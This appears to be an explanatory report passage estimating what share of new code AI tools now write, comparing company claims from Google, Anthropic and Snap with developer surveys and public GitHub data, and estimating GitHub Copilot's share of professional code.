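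Demirer and colleagues estimate that, with all the tools combined, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, they found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 but total use of new apps had not. The marketplace data don't show whether the new apps were poor or users had not yet found them. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that people still have to step in for some technical tasks that AI does badly.

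## How much code does AI write now, and how much of it is Copilot's?

The largest published shares come from companies that build AI. By spring 2026, AI was writing 75% of new code at Google and more than 80% at Anthropic. In a survey of more than 15,000 developers elsewhere, the average developer said coding agents had written 47% of their code in the previous month. Only about a fifth of professional developers now use Copilot at work, so it probably writes around a tenth of professional code, and almost certainly no more than a fifth.

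### What companies have reported

Google has given the longest run of figures. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted, according to Al-Sibai's *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated*. Pichai put the share at "well over 30 percent" in April 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. He also said it had been 50% the previous fall, which slightly rounded up the "nearly half" that the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, gave in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

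Anthropic's figure comes with a clearer method. The company published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, on June 4, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Favaro and Clark counted the lines that staff merged into production code and how many of those they could trace to Claude, the company's AI model. At Snap, the maker of Snapchat, AI's share of code reached 65% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

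| Date | Company | Wording | What the company counted | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Google | "more than a quarter of all new code" | New code that engineers accepted | Al-Sibai |
| April 2025 | Google | "well over 30 percent" | Probably the same | Kanchwala |
| October 2025 | Google | "nearly half of all code" | Probably new code | Alphabet |
| April 2026 | Google | 75%, "AI-generated and approved by engineers" | New code | Kanchwala |
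| April 2026 | Snap | 65% "AI-generated code" | Probably new code | Semafor |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | "more than 80% of the code we merge" | Production lines traced to Claude | Anthropic |

Meta's target was for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit in 2026. If the other 35% used no AI and everyone wrote the same amount, Meta could meet that target with AI involved in only about 49% of its code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guessed in April 2025 that software had written 20% to 30% of the code in some of the company's projects.

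Google's researchers calculated 28.7% for March 2025 when they included most pasted text and 70.6% when they left it out. Pichai gave no formula for his percentages, but his "well over 30 percent" is much closer to the lower figure. If Google had left pasted text out, it could have announced about 70% a year before it announced 75%.

Pichai did not update the share in July 2026. In his prepared remarks for the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), he described a Chrome browser team that expected AI to cut a two-year project to three months.

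Anthropic credits Claude with 80% of its code, but its staff probably type less than the other 20%. Its tracing has gaps, and other programs automatically generated some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude. Suppose that of 1,000 merged lines, Claude wrote 820, such programs generated 90 and people typed 90. Claude wrote 82% of all the lines, but 90% of those written by either Claude or a person.

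The company's leaders had been claiming 90% or more, and Favaro and Clark explain that this looser estimate included scripts and experimental code. Ryan Greenblatt had suspected this in October 2025, when he guessed that Claude wrote about half of merged lines. Anthropic's count seven months later was far higher, though the true share may well have risen that much in between.

The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That is strangely low for an AI company, given that Dohmke had put Copilot's share at "about half" the previous June. Anthropic's engineers were then copying code out of a chat window, and the company may have been unable to trace it to Claude. If so, some of the rise to 80% came from better record-keeping.

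### What developers report

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they said that agents had fully generated 47% of the code they had produced for work in the last month, and that they had written 38% with some AI assistance and 27% with none.

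Those averages add up to 112%. Developers chose a separate range for each category, such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains used its midpoint. Scaled down to total 100%, the averages are roughly 42%, 34% and 24%, so AI had some part in about three-quarters of the code.

Answers varied widely around the averages. About 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% said so, about twice the proportion in Europe. Developers who worked mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, languages common in web software, said that agents wrote 54% to 55% of their code. Those who worked in C and C++ still wrote 38% by hand.

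The 47% is an average across developers, so someone who writes 100 lines a month counts as much as someone who writes 10,000. Some news reports have presented it as a share of all new code, as Cross (2026) did in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*. JetBrains sorted its respondents into three groups. Agents wrote 84% of the code for the 31% of respondents who relied on them most, 40% for a middle group of 47%, and about 10% for the remaining 23%. If each developer in the first group produced three times as much code as each of the others, agents would have written about 61% of the total.

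The first group probably does produce more. Favaro and Clark note that GitHub received roughly one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the average 2025 rate. Agents are the obvious explanation for most of that growth, but they may also commit their work in smaller pieces than people do, so the amount of code may not have grown nearly as fast.

Other surveys asked different questions. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals who had used AI at work in the past year. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the 979 who answered the question about code estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. They expected 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027.

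JetBrains' equivalent figure for mid-2026, about three-quarters, is already above the Sonar group's forecast for 2027, even though JetBrains didn't limit its survey to people who use AI. Some of the difference must come from the wording, since a developer who asked a chatbot one question about a file could count that as "some" assistance, but probably not as significant assistance.

Managers gave even higher numbers. EconoTimes also describes a survey of 200 American technology managers for New Relic, which sells software monitoring. The managers worked at larger companies that already used AI for software engineering. Two-thirds said AI generated or significantly refactored (reorganized) between 51% and 75% of their organization's weekly code. Few managers at that level see most of the code, so theirs is the weakest of these estimates.

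### What shows up on public GitHub

The *Coding Agents Index* (2026), from the research site Amplifying, looks for marks that coding agents leave on their work, such as a line crediting Claude Code. In August 2026, it found such marks on 21% of the 600 most recent pull requests on public GitHub. Another 19% came from simple bots that update the outside software a project relies on. Excluding the bots' pull requests, the agents' share was about 26%.

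The 26% figure is a minimum, because agents don't always leave a mark and developers can remove it. It also excludes completions, which become part of a developer's own commit. But companies report figures so much higher that missing marks may not explain the whole gap. The gap may also be because public GitHub includes many hobby projects and volunteers who pay for their own tools, and excludes most commercial code.

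### Why the numbers differ so much

AI companies have several advantages over the average firm. Their staff can use new models early, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview, and don't have to justify a subscription. The companies can also adapt the tools to their own code.

But access to AI tools and pressure from management to use them may matter more than whether a company builds AI. The software company that He and colleagues studied had both, and AI's share of its pull requests reached about 90%.

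Companies also choose whether to publish their figures, so the published ones probably come from the high end of the range, even if all of them are accurate. A company with a share of 15% has little reason to tell investors, while Google had good reason to publish its share. McKenna (2024), in Fortune, contrasted Pichai's first figure with complaints that technology companies were promoting AI on earnings calls without showing results. A year later, Ashkenazi cited "nearly half" when an analyst asked where Alphabet could save money.

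Self-estimates and logs can differ even for the same person. Suppose a developer finishes ten tasks in a month. She gives four to an agent, which writes 2,000 lines, and writes 500 lines herself for the other six. A log of merged lines would show an AI share of 80%. If she estimated the share from memory, she might well think of tasks, or of where her time went, and say 40%.

The error could also go the other way, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. The company expects the real effect was somewhat smaller.

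### From completions to agents

In 2024, the main published figures for the share of code written by AI were based on completions. Two years later, 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily, according to JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026).

Agents spread as models became able to finish longer jobs. Favaro and Clark cite METR's estimates of the longest software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The estimate rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

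A developer might ask an agent to add a way to export invoices. The agent searches the project for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads any error messages and tries again until the tests pass. It can then open a pull request, and the developer may not have typed any code or accepted any suggestions.

For this reason, the later figures do not measure the same thing as GitHub's 46%. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 characters in files where Copilot is on, 460 of them accepted from completions. She then has an agent write another 4,000 characters elsewhere in the project. The AI share is still 46% by GitHub's old measure, which probably counted only code accepted with the tab key. As a share of everything she merges, it is 89%, even though completions have not improved.

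This made Windsurf's percentages jump overnight, and Google's figures may contain a similar break. Google's engineers relied mainly on completions at the time of its 2024 figure, but in April 2026 Pichai described the work as "truly agentic". He did not say whether Google had changed its formula to include agents' edits.

Review has changed too. In 2023 Dohmke expected developers to keep checking all of the AI's code. Amplifying examined 268 agent-written pull requests that projects merged in July and August 2026, excluding individuals' projects with little following. No human reviewed 54.5% of them on GitHub. Someone may have read the code before opening a pull request, and small teams often merged their own work unreviewed before agents existed. Still, Google's standard of "approved by engineers" is stricter than the one many public projects apply.

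### Copilot's part

Little or none of the code in the highest company figures comes from Copilot. Anthropic counts only Claude's code. Google's engineers use the company's own Gemini models, and some Google DeepMind staff may also use Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

Copilot was the most widely used AI coding tool for years, but JetBrains found that Claude Code had overtaken it by mid-2026. The table gives the percentage of professional developers who used each tool at work, and many used more than one.

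| Tool | Earlier figure | May–July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 18% (January 2026) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year earlier) | 21% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 3% (January 2026) | 16% |
| Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI | 18% (January 2026) | 12% |

This Codex shares only its name and maker with the older model that first powered Copilot. The January figures come from a separate survey of more than 10,000 developers by JetBrains (2026), so a change of a few points could be noise, but Claude Code's rise is far too large to be. JetBrains sells AI tools that compete with Copilot, though it weights its results to correct for having too many of its own customers among the respondents.

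Copilot has fared worse among agents that open pull requests on public GitHub. In the week ending October 26, the last full week covered by Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), Copilot's agent opened 12,025 pull requests, Cursor's agents 119,000 and Claude Code about 1.6 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Copilot because it misses code that developers write with Copilot in their editor and commit under their own names. Amplifying can count the Copilot agent's pull requests exactly because they appear under the agent's own account.

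A later count in Amplifying (2026) shows only 170 pull requests from Copilot's agent in the week to November 23. This is almost certainly a tracking error, because the count for Jules, Google's agent, fell sharply to nine at the same time.

If the 21% of developers who use Copilot produce as much code per person as other developers, and Copilot writes half of their code, as Dohmke said in 2024, then it writes roughly 10% of all professional code. Even if it wrote all of their code, its share would be only 21%.

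The real figure could be lower than 10%, because many of these developers also use other tools and Dohmke's "about half" probably applied only to files with Copilot switched on. It could also be higher, because Copilot now has an agent, which may have raised the share of code it writes for the people who still use it.
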